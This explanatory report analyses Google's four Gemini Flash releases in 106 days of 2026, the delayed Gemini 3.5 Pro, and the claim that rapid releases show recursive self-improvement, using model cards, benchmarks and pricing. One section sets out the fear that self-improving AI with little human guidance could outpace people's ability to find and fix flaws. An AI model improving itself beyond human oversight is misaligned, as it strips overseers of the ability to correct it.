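# Google's Four Flash Models, the Missing Gemini 3.5 Pro and the Claim of Recursive Self-Improvement

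## What was reported in September 2026, and the terms it uses

Gemini is Google's family of general-purpose AI models. They take in text, images, audio and video, and write text and computer code. They run in the Gemini app, Google Search and software that other companies build on them. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, develops them in several sizes. Through the summer of 2026, the Flash and Pro lines got most of the attention. Flash models are fast and cheap, while Pro models are larger and more expensive and included Google's flagships.

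On September 3, 2026, the business magazine Fortune published an article about the gap between Google's Flash and Pro lines. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) claimed that Google was slipping behind in the largest models. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June, but customers were still waiting for it in September. The article also claimed that Google had begun pointing to the pace of its Flash releases as a sign of leadership in recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly helps to build more capable successors, each better at building the next, with little human guidance.

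Shao's claim that Google was slipping had solid support. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines results from many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one score. Google's highest-ranked model that week, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was in tenth place, and Meta's chief AI officer was mocking Google on X after a new Meta model had passed all of Google's models on the index. A day earlier, Oberoi (2026) had also remarked, in *Gemini 3.8 Flash is out with a new focus on cybersecurity*, that Google had no new frontier model in sight. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given date.

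The claim about RSI had less evidence behind it. Shao quoted a post on X in which a Google DeepMind researcher, Shunyu Yao, called 3.8 Flash a leap for RSI, and a sentence from the launch announcement about AI agents that evaluate and refine the models. Google did advertise its pace. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash takes on bigger AI models* quotes Pichai's post on X, "Our 3rd Flash release in just 6 wks", and Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* places the boast about six weeks a few lines from the sentence about agents. But nobody at Google argued in these passages that quick releases prove self-improvement. Shao inferred that connection, which is a fair interpretation of what Google was hinting at.

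The account above covers one week in September. Google announced a much larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30 and released it generally on October 13. Two more models, Carbon and Neon, followed in November. Kavukcuoglu announced Carbon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026), and Constantin reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) that Neon ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index. All three models are named after chemical elements instead of using the Flash and Pro labels.

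### Four releases, 106 days

Shao gave the total without the dates behind it. They are easy to recover.

| Model | Release date (2026) | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19 | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 21 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2 | 20 |

Google launched 3.5 Flash at I/O, its annual developer conference. ForkLog's *Google Unveils ‘Most Powerful’ AI Model Gemini* reproduced the company's May 19 post announcing that the model was generally available that day. The July date for 3.6 Flash comes from Google Cloud's documentation page *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, and the equivalent page for 3.7 Flash, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, gives August 13. That was a Thursday, which agrees with Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026), and it fits the "three weeks" after 3.6 Flash mentioned in Google's *Introducing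 Gemini 3.7 Flash*. Oberoi covered the launch of 3.8 Flash on September 2.

The headline figure of four Flash models in 106 days slightly overstates Google's pace. The period begins with the release of 3.5 Flash, so it leaves out the work on that model. Google then updated Flash three times, or about once every 35 days on average. The updates were unevenly spaced, as more than half of the period passed before the first and the other two came within 43 days of it. If anything needs explaining, it is the faster pace from late July on. The models also became outdated quickly. Google Cloud lists November 19, 121 days after the release of 3.6 Flash, as the day it would stop supporting that model on its platform for businesses.

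The count also leaves out four other Flash models, which would bring the total to eight. On July 21, alongside 3.6 Flash, Google announced 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model for high-volume work, and 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised model for finding and repairing security flaws in software. A second Cyber model accompanied 3.8 Flash in September. Google restricted both Cyber models to governments and other organisations it trusted, because attackers could also use a tool that finds flaws. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) also lists a video generator, Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash. Leaving these models out is reasonable if the purpose is to follow successive versions of one general-purpose product, and Google counts the same way when it speaks of three Flash releases in six weeks.

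### What separates Flash from Pro

The size of a model usually means the number of its parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A larger model does more arithmetic for each piece of text it produces, so it is slower and more expensive to run, but it can usually store more knowledge and handle harder problems. Google charges by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. Kilpatrick wrote in *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you*, Google's announcement to developers, that Gemini 3 Flash cost less than a quarter as much as Gemini 3 Pro.

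The labels rank models within a generation, so a new Flash can outperform an older Pro. Kilpatrick reported that 3 Flash beat 2.5 Pro on many benchmarks. In May 2026, Google's launch post *Gemini 3.5* reported that 3.5 Flash outperformed the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro on several difficult tests of coding and multi-step work, while producing text four times as fast as other frontier models. Android Central's *Google thinks Gemini 3.5 Flash can finally make AI agents more useful* (2026) interpreted this as an attempt to end the tradeoff between speed and performance. The name "Flash" therefore indicates a model's price and speed relative to other Gemini models of its time, but is a poor guide to its absolute capability.

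Shao wrongly described Flash as the smallest and fastest of Google's models. Google Cloud's documentation places 3.7 Flash between Pro and Flash-Lite. Flash also costs more than Flash-Lite. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* lists 3.6 Flash at $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, and 3.5 Flash-Lite at $0.30 and $2.50. It also calls Flash-Lite the fastest model of the 3.5 series, at 350 output tokens a second. Gemini Nano, which runs on the chip inside Google's Pixel phones, sits below both.

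This distinction bears on why Google updated Flash so quickly. Flash-Lite is smaller, yet Google released only one new Flash-Lite in those 106 days, compared with four models in the main Flash line, so small size alone was not enough to produce rapid updates. The main Flash line was in the middle of the range. It also had the most users, since Google made 3.5 Flash the default in the Gemini app, which passed a billion monthly users that August, and in the AI Mode of its search engine.

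### Pretraining, post-training and agents

Developers train a model like Gemini in stages. The first, pretraining, is long and expensive. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous amount of data, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the errors. Over trillions of tokens, the model acquires a broad store of knowledge and patterns. Engineers call the result a base model. It can continue a text convincingly, but it is not yet a good assistant and may respond to a question by producing more questions.

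Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Programming suits this method because a computer can run the code and check whether it works. Post-training can also be a large undertaking, but a team can repeat it on the same base model without redoing the pretraining.

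Google's July announcement has an example of each kind of work. The company made 3.5 Flash Cyber, a new product with its own name, by post-training the finished 3.5 Flash on security problems. In the same post, Google disclosed that it had started pretraining Gemini 4, its most ambitious run so far. Pichai said in remarks published that month by 9to5Google (2026) that the next generation of frontier models would need "much larger base models", which requires a new pretraining run because post-training does not enlarge an existing model. The version number on a release does not show which kind of work went into it, and a jump from 3.7 to 3.8 could in principle mean either.

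A model also differs from an agent. On its own, a model takes an input and returns an output. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and feeds the results back so the model can choose its next step. Google's personal assistant Gemini Spark is an agent. It ran on 3.5 Flash when Google introduced it in May, and in August Google switched it to 3.7 Flash without changing the product's name or job.

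In an agentic loop, an agent acts, checks the result and acts again with little human input. In May, Google showed a loop in which one agent built a video game and another played it, and the game improved over repeated rounds. Such a loop improves the game without changing the model. A loop can improve a model only if its output is used in training, which is why the sentence about agents in the September announcement deserves a close look.

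### Recursive self-improvement

Shao explained RSI as a model improving its own code and so producing ever more capable versions of itself. This common shorthand is slightly misleading, because most of what a modern model can do resides in its parameters, which nobody writes line by line. AI helps to improve AI mainly through the work around training: picking the data, designing tasks and scoring rules for reinforcement learning, writing the training software, running experiments and deciding which results to trust. The process becomes recursive when the new model takes over that work and does it better than the old one did, so that the next model arrives sooner or is stronger. One round of help, such as a programmer using a chatbot to write training code faster, is not enough. As Shao noted, AI companies had been using one generation of models to help build the next for some time, usually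 with a good deal of human oversight.

By that standard, nobody had achieved RSI in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, from early August, defined full RSI as the point where AI can repeatedly help build increasingly powerful successors with minimal human guidance, and reported that the industry had not reached it. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the vast computing infrastructure that training requires. But parts of the loop were emerging, as frontier models were beginning to automate research.

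The same article shows how seriously people took the idea by then. OpenAI had recruited Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, to lead its work on RSI. Recursive Superintelligence, another company, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with several colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which aimed to speed up and eventually automate machine-learning research and planned to start by improving its own AI designs. Google was supplying money and computing power. Investors and researchers were therefore already alert to such language when Google mentioned recursive refinement in a product announcement a month later, which is a reason to read the wording carefully but not to think it false.

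Safety researchers fear RSI because a model that improves itself with little human input could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly become far more intelligent than all of humanity. People might then have no time to find and fix dangerous flaws in one generation before it built the next.

Fortune's two claims are in some tension. If AI was speeding up Google's research, the benefit appeared in the middle of the range but not at the top, where Google most needed it. Shao raised the possibility that smaller models are easier to improve by such methods, but could not settle why Google had released new Flash models and not 3.5 Pro. Even if 3.5 Pro had shipped on time, it would still be unclear whether speed is evidence of self-improvement. A company might release a new model every three weeks because AI does much of its research, because it repeats its post-training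 on an existing base, or because it has started to give version numbers to changes it would once have saved for a bigger launch.

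## How Google released four Flash models in 106 days

Google publishes a model card with each Gemini release, describing the model's basis, limits and safety results. The cards for the Flash models contain little about training, but each has a "Model dependencies" entry where Google names the earlier model it started from. These entries are the best public evidence on whether Google kept training the same base model or pretrained a new one each time.

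### One base or several

The entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the card for the September model, is a single sentence: "Gemini 3.8 Flash is based on Gemini 3.7 Flash." For architecture, training data, hardware and software, Google refers the reader to the card for 3.7 Flash. That card refers to 3.6 Flash, and the 3.6 card to 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) refers to Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) to Gemini 3 Pro, from the month before. The chain ends with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), where the same entry describes the model as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model".

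Anyone looking up how Google trained 3.8 Flash therefore ends up with a November 2025 document, which describes Gemini 3 Pro as a sparse mixture-of-experts model. This design divides parameters into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them, so a model can have many parameters without using them all on every token. Google pretrained Gemini 3 Pro on web pages, code, images, audio and video. The post-training data included examples of instructions, human preferences, and reinforcement-learning tasks with multi-step problems and mathematical proofs.

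"Based on" cannot mean the same thing at every step of the chain. Gemini 3 Flash is smaller than Gemini 3 Pro, so Google cannot have made it just by training Gemini 3 Pro for longer. Developers often produce a small model by distillation, which trains it to imitate the outputs of a large one. The entry is consistent with distillation, but Google did not say what method it used. The step from 3 Flash to 3.5 Flash is also unclear. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* that the new model cost three times as much as 3 Flash Preview. Google may have enlarged the model or just decided to charge more.

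The later updates look more like repeated work on one model. All four Flash models accept up to a million tokens of input and produce up to 64,000. Google advertised 3.8 Flash as running at the same speed as 3.7 Flash. In the 3.7 model card, it attributed that model to "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation". When Google disclosed the Gemini 4 pretraining run in July, it didn't mention one for Flash. This evidence doesn't rule out a new base model, since a pretraining run could have started months earlier.

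The strongest reason to doubt that Google only repeated its post-training is the change in knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. The cutoff was January 2025 for 3.5 Flash, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, but Google gave March 2026 for 3.6 Flash. Google must have trained 3.6 Flash on newer material to add fourteen months of facts. However, the model cards' references for its training data lead to a document from November 2025, which cannot describe data from the following March.

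According to the next two cards, users of 3.7 and 3.8 Flash can expect up-to-date information in some domains, but in others the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, "in line with the Gemini 3 Model Family". A base pretrained from scratch on data up to March 2026 should know recent events in nearly all domains. Patchy knowledge would be expected from an old base with extra training on selected newer material. That extra training may have been substantial. Developers sometimes resume next-token prediction on fresh data before repeating post-training, a step known as continued pretraining, and Google's phrase "based on" would cover it.

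Google most likely kept one base model from the Gemini 3 family, trained it further on newer data between 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, and continued post-training it through the summer. The model cards do not show how much of each kind of training went into any one release, but they make it very unlikely that Google pretrained four separate models from scratch in 106 days.

### What each release changed

| Model | Release date (2026) | Launch price per million tokens (input / output) | Knowledge cutoff | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro |
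|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19 | $1.50 / $9.00 | January 2025 | 37% | 76.2% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 21 | $1.50 / $7.50 | March 2026 | 49% | 78.0% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13 | $0.75 / $3.75 (introductory) | March 2026 in some domains, January 2025 in others | 65.3% | 85.8% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2 | $0.75 / $3.75 (introductory) | March 2026 in some domains, January 2025 in others | 73.7% | 89.4% | 61.6% |

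All three benchmarks test a model as a programming agent. In DeepSWE, the agent has to turn a short request into a working change in an existing body of code. Terminal-bench consists of tasks at a computer's command line, and SWE-Bench Pro covers various coding jobs. Most of the scores come from Google's model cards. The DeepSWE and Terminal-bench scores for 3.8 Flash come from *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, the software company Vellum's explanation of Google's launch table. The SWE-Bench Pro scores for 3.7 and 3.8 Flash come from Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*.

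Gemini 3.5 Flash was a big improvement on 3 Flash. Scores rose from 58.0% to 76.2% on Terminal-bench and from 33.6% to 72.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. But Google had five months to make these gains, and nearly all of that time came before the 106 days began.

Google aimed mainly to make 3.6 Flash more efficient. It used 17% fewer output tokens than 3.5 Flash on the Intelligence Index tests, and Google saw reductions of up to 65% on DeepSWE. Google also cut the price of output tokens by a sixth. Together, the 17% reduction in tokens and the lower price would cut spending on output tokens by about 31% for the same work (0.83 × 0.83 ≈ 0.69).

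Besides its gain on DeepSWE, 3.6 Flash improved from 78.4% to 83.0% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can operate a computer as a person would, and from 49.7% to 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. It improved most at recalling details from very long texts, doubling its score from 26.6% to 54.0% on a test with eight items hidden in about a million tokens.

Gemini 3.7 Flash brought the largest jump in coding. It scored 43.6% on FrontierCode, which measures whether code is good enough for real products, up from 34.4%. On GDP.pdf, a test of understanding complex documents, the score rose from 22.0% to 34.0%. A few results hardly moved, and on CharXiv, which asks questions about scientific charts, 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than its predecessor (84.5% against 85.2%). Google attributed the release to developer feedback and to "algorithmic innovations" that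 it planned to bring to future models, but it didn't explain what the innovations were.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had just taken charge of Google DeepMind, presented the improvement as a three-month trend. According to *Gemini 3.7 Flash正式发布，谷歌真的急了* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site ifanr, he posted a chart in which the score on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, rose from 13.4% with 3.5 Flash to 30.4% with 3.7 Flash. The 3.7 card lists 17.0% for 3.6 Flash, so almost four fifths of the gain came in the last three weeks of that period.

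Gemini 3.8 Flash was a more uneven update. It scored much higher than 3.7 Flash on DeepSWE, and it rose from 30.9% to 38.1% on a simulation of bank customer service. But it gained only one point on GDP.pdf, and it fell from 45.7% to 45.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Google credited the gains in coding and reasoning to several innovations, including the agentic loops that had caught Shao's attention and "rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity".

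As Google released Flash models more often, the table shows faster gains on DeepSWE but not on SWE-Bench Pro. On DeepSWE, Flash gained about 0.19 percentage points a day between May and July, then 0.71 a day up to the release of 3.7 Flash and 0.42 a day up to 3.8 Flash. On SWE-Bench Pro, the rate stayed close to 0.06 points a day throughout. By that measure, Google was improving Flash at a steady pace and releasing smaller improvements more often. These rates are rough, because a release date is not the date on which Google finished training a model, and Google may not have run the tests in the same way each time.

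### Scores that do not compare

Several benchmarks changed version during the summer, which makes it easy to compare the wrong numbers. In the May card, 3.5 Flash scored 1656 on GDPval-AA, a test of office work. The July card uses a second version of the test, on which 3.6 Flash scored 1421, up from 1349 for 3.5 Flash. The scores are Elo ratings, which express how often a model wins in direct comparisons with others, so they can be compared only within one version of the test and its field of competitors. 9to5Google left out the version number when it reported the July scores, which could easily have misled readers who remembered the May figure.

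The computer-use test changed even more. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 83.0% on OSWorld-Verified in July, and 3.7 Flash scored 47.9% on OSWorld-2.0 in August. The newer test is much harder, and 3.6 Flash scored only 33.8% on it. Google also began reporting HLE-Verified, a different version of Humanity's Last Exam, on which 3.7 Flash scored 53.6% and 3.8 Flash 54.9%. In the August card, it added Terminal-bench 3.0, on which the model scored 14.9%, next to version 2.1, on which it scored 85.8%. Developers have a good reason to move to harder tests, because a benchmark on which every model scores above 80% no longer separates them well. But the change also means that Google reported few tests for all four releases.

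Google's documents give different scores for the same models on the same version of a benchmark, Terminal-bench 2.1. Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 85.8% in its model card but 81.6% in Google Cloud's developer guide, while 3.8 Flash scores 89.4% in the launch table but 90.8% in the guide. The improvement from 3.7 to 3.8 Flash is therefore 3.6 points using the card and launch table, or 9.2 points using the guide. The results of agentic tests depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and on how long the model may work. Google may have used different settings for these scores, but the guide doesn't explain the difference.

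Google's reported DeepSWE score for 3.6 Flash also varied slightly, from 49% in July to 48.6% in the August card and 49.0% in the August launch post. 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.8 Flash rolling out three weeks after last release* (2026) includes a note on an updated DeepSWE score for 3.8 Flash. A difference of a point or two between neighbouring releases should therefore carry little weight.

### Better models and longer work

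Modern models write out reasoning before they answer, and an agent may go through many steps, all of which takes computation. A benchmark score therefore depends on both what the model has learned and how much computation it uses on each task. A developer can raise the score by increasing either, but only a model that has learned more gives customers better results for the same amount of computing.

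By this standard, 3.6 Flash was a clear improvement. It scored higher than 3.5 Flash while using fewer tokens, and Google reported that it needed fewer reasoning steps and tool calls to finish long tasks. The next two releases do more work per task. Google wrote that 3.7 Flash "thinks more diligently" and puts more effort into planning and tool calls. It attributed 3.8 Flash's gains to "a core design choice: 3.8 Flash works harder". On complex tasks, 3.8 Flash takes extra reasoning steps, calls tools repeatedly and sometimes uses more tokens.

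Shao reported that Artificial Analysis found 3.8 Flash at its high setting cost about 40% more per task than 3.7 Flash, although the two models had the same price per token. The firm attributed the difference to 30% more output tokens per task and to more turns in the agentic tests. At each turn, which is one round of acting and checking, the model generally has to reprocess the record of its earlier steps, so extra turns also raise the cost of input tokens.

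The scores of 3.8 Flash fit this explanation. It improved most on long tasks, where an agent can run its code, notice a failure and try again. It barely improved on Humanity's Last Exam, where a model that doesn't know the relevant fact gains little from working longer. If Google had given 3.8 Flash much more knowledge, its exam score should have risen more.

3.8 Flash gained from better training as well as more computation. Extra steps help only if the model uses them well, and a weaker agent may repeat the same mistake or break code that already worked. Google listed "reduced execution loops" among the improvements in 3.6 Flash, so earlier models evidently wasted some of their steps. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to check its work and change course. Without a test that compares the scores of 3.7 and 3.8 Flash at the same average cost per task, it is unclear how much of the gain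 came from training and how much from computation.

Customers have some control over this through effort levels, which Google also calls thinking levels. Developers can set each request to low, medium or high. The model's parameters stay the same, but it tends to reason for longer at higher levels. Google Cloud recommends high for problems such as reasoning about videos of an hour or more, and low for simple jobs such as searching a transcript. The default for 3.7 and 3.8 Flash is medium, so a score achieved on high involves more reasoning, and costs more, than what customers get by default.

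Gemini 3.8 Flash was in part a different compromise between quality and cost, which Google sold under the next version number. Google Cloud wrote in its developer guide that the model gives better accuracy "at the cost of higher token consumption". *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google Cloud's reference page for the model, advises customers who are short of computing power to choose a lower effort level or use 3.7 Flash instead.

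### Why small models are cheaper to experiment on

Most ideas for improving a model do not work, and researchers usually find out only by trying them. In a typical post-training experiment, a team takes a copy of the model, changes one thing, such as the mix of practice tasks or the way a program scores the answers, trains the copy for a while and tests it against the original. As a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters active for each token. If N is ten times as large, the same experiment takes ten times as much computation.

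Reinforcement learning is also faster and cheaper with a small model. The model has to attempt each task, often many times, and an attempt at a programming task can run to thousands of tokens. Each token takes longer and costs more to produce with a large model. Testing a large model after training costs more for the same reason.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory has 100 units of computing power for one month. A trial uses 10 units on its small model and all 100 on its large one, so the laboratory can test ten ideas on the small model or one on the large model. If each idea independently has a 20% chance of producing a useful improvement, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, compared with 20% for the single idea tested on the large model. On average, the small model yields two useful improvements a month and the large model one every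 five months. If ten teams run the small trials in parallel, they can also get all the results in the time one trial takes.

Google's situation seems to have resembled this, though nobody outside the company knows the real ratio. Shao, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Flash models need less computing capacity to modify than the larger Pro models, so several research teams could test different approaches in parallel. The part of the Journal's report that Shao relayed does not name its sources, but the claim agrees with the basic arithmetic, and the opposite would be surprising.

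The example overstates the benefit of working on the small model because it treats an improvement to either model as equally valuable. A company that wants a frontier model needs ideas that still work on a large one, and some do not. Trying ideas on a small model first is still a sensible way to choose which ones deserve an expensive trial. Google promised to bring the innovations in 3.7 Flash to future models, so Flash was both a product and a way to test ideas for larger models.

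Experiments on smaller models need less computing power, which helps explain why Flash advanced faster than Pro. But Flash was presumably no larger in May, so its size does not explain why its development sped up in late July. Earlier investments may be part of the reason. Shao cited reports that Google had been moving researchers and computing power to coding since the beginning of the year, and that by April it had a special coding team, with Kavukcuoglu and Google co-founder Sergey Brin directly involved. The large gains on coding tests in August and September fit that timing.

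Another part of the pace was a decision about when to publish. On Alphabet's July 22 earnings call, the day after 3.6 Flash was released, Pichai signalled that future models would arrive close to monthly, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race*. A team that expects to release every month or so will ship whatever improvements it has ready. The next two Flash models arrived sooner than Pichai had suggested.

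### Demand, prices and scarce computing power

Google also had commercial reasons to put its effort into Flash. Shao reported that Google's models were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach them, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. Pichai gives both numbers in a transcript of the July earnings call on the site AllMind. In Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call*, the company's text of his remarks from the previous quarter, he gives "more than 16 billion", up from 10 billion the quarter before that. Use therefore more than doubled in half a year, although growth slowed from about 60% in one quarter to about 38% in the next.

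These totals cover all the models Google sells through its API, so Flash's share of the demand can't be worked out from them. But Flash was the obvious model for customers who run many agents, because an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one job and the customer pays for every token. When Google launched 3.6 Flash, Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) said that competition had shifted from bragging about benchmarks to offering the best model at the lowest price. It also said that customers were turning to open models, which anyone can download and run, partly because these can be cheaper.

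Google's prices over the year show the pressure it was under. Willison's comparison implies that 3 Flash Preview cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Google tripled both prices with 3.5 Flash in May, which brought the output price to three quarters of the $12 it charged for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It cut the output price to $7.50 in July, and in August it set an introductory price of $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output, which it also applied to 3.6 Flash. Even at that discount, Flash cost more per token than it had at the start of the year. In October Google released a large model, Gemini 4 Argon. Google's *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon* lists it at $4 for input and $20 for output from the beginning of December, more than five times the introductory price of Flash.

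The discount ends on December 31, 2026, and the next day 3.6 and 3.7 Flash both return to $1.50 and $7.50. If the price of 3.8 Flash also doubles, a task at its high setting will cost about 2.8 times what it cost on 3.7 Flash in August, because the doubling comes on top of the 40% increase that Artificial Analysis measured. Customers who moved to each new Flash model may find that the last two made their agents better and considerably more expensive.

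Computing power was scarce throughout. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that Google's cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year and said that the company continued to be "supply-constrained", which he called a sign of momentum. A smaller model lets a company that is short of chips serve more customers with the same machines. Any improvement to Flash also reached the market at once through Google products that already ran on it. Shao concluded that rising demand and limited supply gave Google a commercial reason to keep improving Flash.

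That argument is sound but incomplete, because some of Google's choices do not fit it well. A seller that cannot meet demand would normally raise its prices, but Google halved them. The most likely reason is that it wanted to win developers from its competitors while those developers were still deciding which models to build on, even if that made the shortage worse. Gemini 3.8 Flash does not fit well either. Gemini 3.6 Flash freed capacity by using 17% fewer tokens, but 3.8 Flash uses it up again by writing 30% more tokens per task. By September, Google was evidently willing to use scarce computing power to get better results.

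The shortage also affected Google's own staff, who had to compete for computing power to use AI in their work, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Android Authority. It is less certain how far the shortage held back research on the largest models. *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript page on the Taiwanese investment site Statement Dog, includes a summary of the July call. According to that summary, Google gives computing power first to developing artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work), then to Search, YouTube and Cloud. If Google kept to that order, paying customers' needs should not have deprived its frontier research of computing power, and the shortage explains its interest in Flash better than it explains the absence of 3.5 Pro.

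## Why Gemini 3.5 Pro did not ship

Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro on May 19, 2026, the day it released 3.5 Flash. Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues* quotes the launch post, in which Google wrote that its staff were already using the model and that the company looked "forward to rolling it out next month." According to eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here*, Pichai said at a press briefing before the conference that Google was still testing and refining the model, but that everyone would get it in June.

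Google needed the new model because its newest Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, dated from February. Sophia and Singh wrote in the Reuters report *Alphabet's Gemini delay, spending worries loom over earnings* that Google had built 3.5 Pro especially to catch up with its rivals in coding tools and agentic tasks.

In the first reported delay, Google moved the general release of Gemini 3.5 Pro from June to July, according to a Business Insider report cited by Enterprise DNA (2026), a data-training company. In the meantime, selected business customers had a limited preview, and Google collected their feedback. The model did not arrive in July either. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, counted three missed deadlines by August but dated only two of them, in June and mid-July.

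In the most detailed account of the delay, Bloomberg's Julia Love and Davey Alba reported on July 16 that 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule because its coding fell short of Google's internal goals. Google had changed Gemini's training data in late June to try to improve its coding, but one person told Bloomberg that the results were disappointing. 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* (2026) took the timing as a sign that Google had reset development after the May announcement. That is plausible because Google would have had to retrain the model on the new data and then test it, so it had probably given up on a June release before the month was over.

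Bloomberg was evidently measuring "months behind" from an earlier plan, since the model had missed its public date by just over two weeks. The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule* mentions that Google was widely expected to release the model at the May conference, 58 days before the Bloomberg report.

When Google launched 3.6 Flash on July 21, it said that 3.5 Pro was in testing with partners. Pichai said little more about 3.5 Pro on the earnings call the next day. According to a Reuters report on the site of the stock exchange operator Euronext, he kept returning to Flash and said of Gemini 4, "I think people will be pleased". A spokesperson told Nolan in August that 3.5 Pro was still in testing. Shao noted that Google's website listed it as "coming soon" on September 3. The next large model that Google announced was Gemini 4 Argon.

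### Why a better Flash made Pro harder to release

Developers usually train several candidate versions of a model and choose among them before a release. Shao, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Google discarded candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough over Flash.

The reason is that a larger model costs more to use. Suppose Flash completes a share *p*(Flash) of a customer's tasks at a cost of *c*(Flash) per attempt, Pro completes *p*(Pro) at a cost of *c*(Pro), and a completed task is worth *V*. Pro is the better purchase only if

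*V* × (*p*(Pro) − *p*(Flash)) > *c*(Pro) − *c*(Flash).

In a hypothetical case where an attempt costs $1 on Flash and $4 on Pro, and a completed task is worth $20, Pro is the better buy only if its success rate is more than 15 percentage points higher. If Google halves the price of Flash, Pro needs a lead of more than 17.5 points. Google faces a similar trade-off with its chips, because the computing power that serves one Pro request could serve several Flash requests, and it was already short of capacity.

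Google made Flash both better and cheaper over the summer, and each change raised the standard for Pro. A hypothetical 3.5 Pro that scored 60% on DeepSWE would have led Flash by 23 points in May and 11 in July, then trailed it by 5 in August. At 3.1 Pro's price of $12 per million output tokens, it would have cost a third more than Flash in May and more than three times as much in August.

Gemini 3.5 Flash had already outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro in May, and The Decoder reported in July that 3.6 Flash also consistently beat 3.1 Pro, at a much lower price. A new Pro model with a narrow lead might have been out of date within weeks.

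Flash's progress explains the later part of the delay better than its start. When Google missed its June date for Pro, 3.5 Flash was still the only Flash model of that generation on sale. Google's researchers may have been comparing Pro with a stronger internal version of Flash, since the company told Bloomberg in mid-July that partners were testing an upgrade. But there is also evidence that Google was comparing Pro with competitors' models. Cai's Reuters investigation, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, cited two people who said that Google delayed Pro after internal tests showed it lagging behind rivals in areas such as coding.

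Weak coding probably stopped the June release of Gemini 3.5 Pro, and Flash's faster improvement then made it harder for any later candidate to qualify. A large model that trails its competitors at the job Google built it for is too weak, whereas one that only fails to beat Flash may be good but look unnecessary next to an unusually good small model.

Holding the model back also had a downside. Freddy Vega, who runs the Latin American education company Platzi, said that Google's Flash model was slower and more expensive than its predecessor and far less capable than its competitors. The Next Web reported that his team had switched to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. But Google was already pretraining Gemini 4, so a late 3.5 Pro would have been the flagship only briefly. That may have made Google less willing to release a mediocre version, although nobody at the company has said so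 publicly.

### What employees blamed

Most of what is known about the causes comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Another report, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), draws on interviews with staff about the mood inside Google DeepMind.

| Report | Date (2026) | People who spoke to the reporters | Google's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, relayed by The Next Web | July 16 | Ten current and former employees, one of whom described the disappointing data update | It was "shipping quickly" across many models and testing 3.5 Pro with partners |
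| Axios | July 23 | Half a dozen current and former Google DeepMind employees | It disputed that low morale was holding back its models |
| Nolan, for Fortune | August 10 | Three current employees and one former employee | 3.5 Pro was in testing, and Google needed to improve at coding and agentic work |
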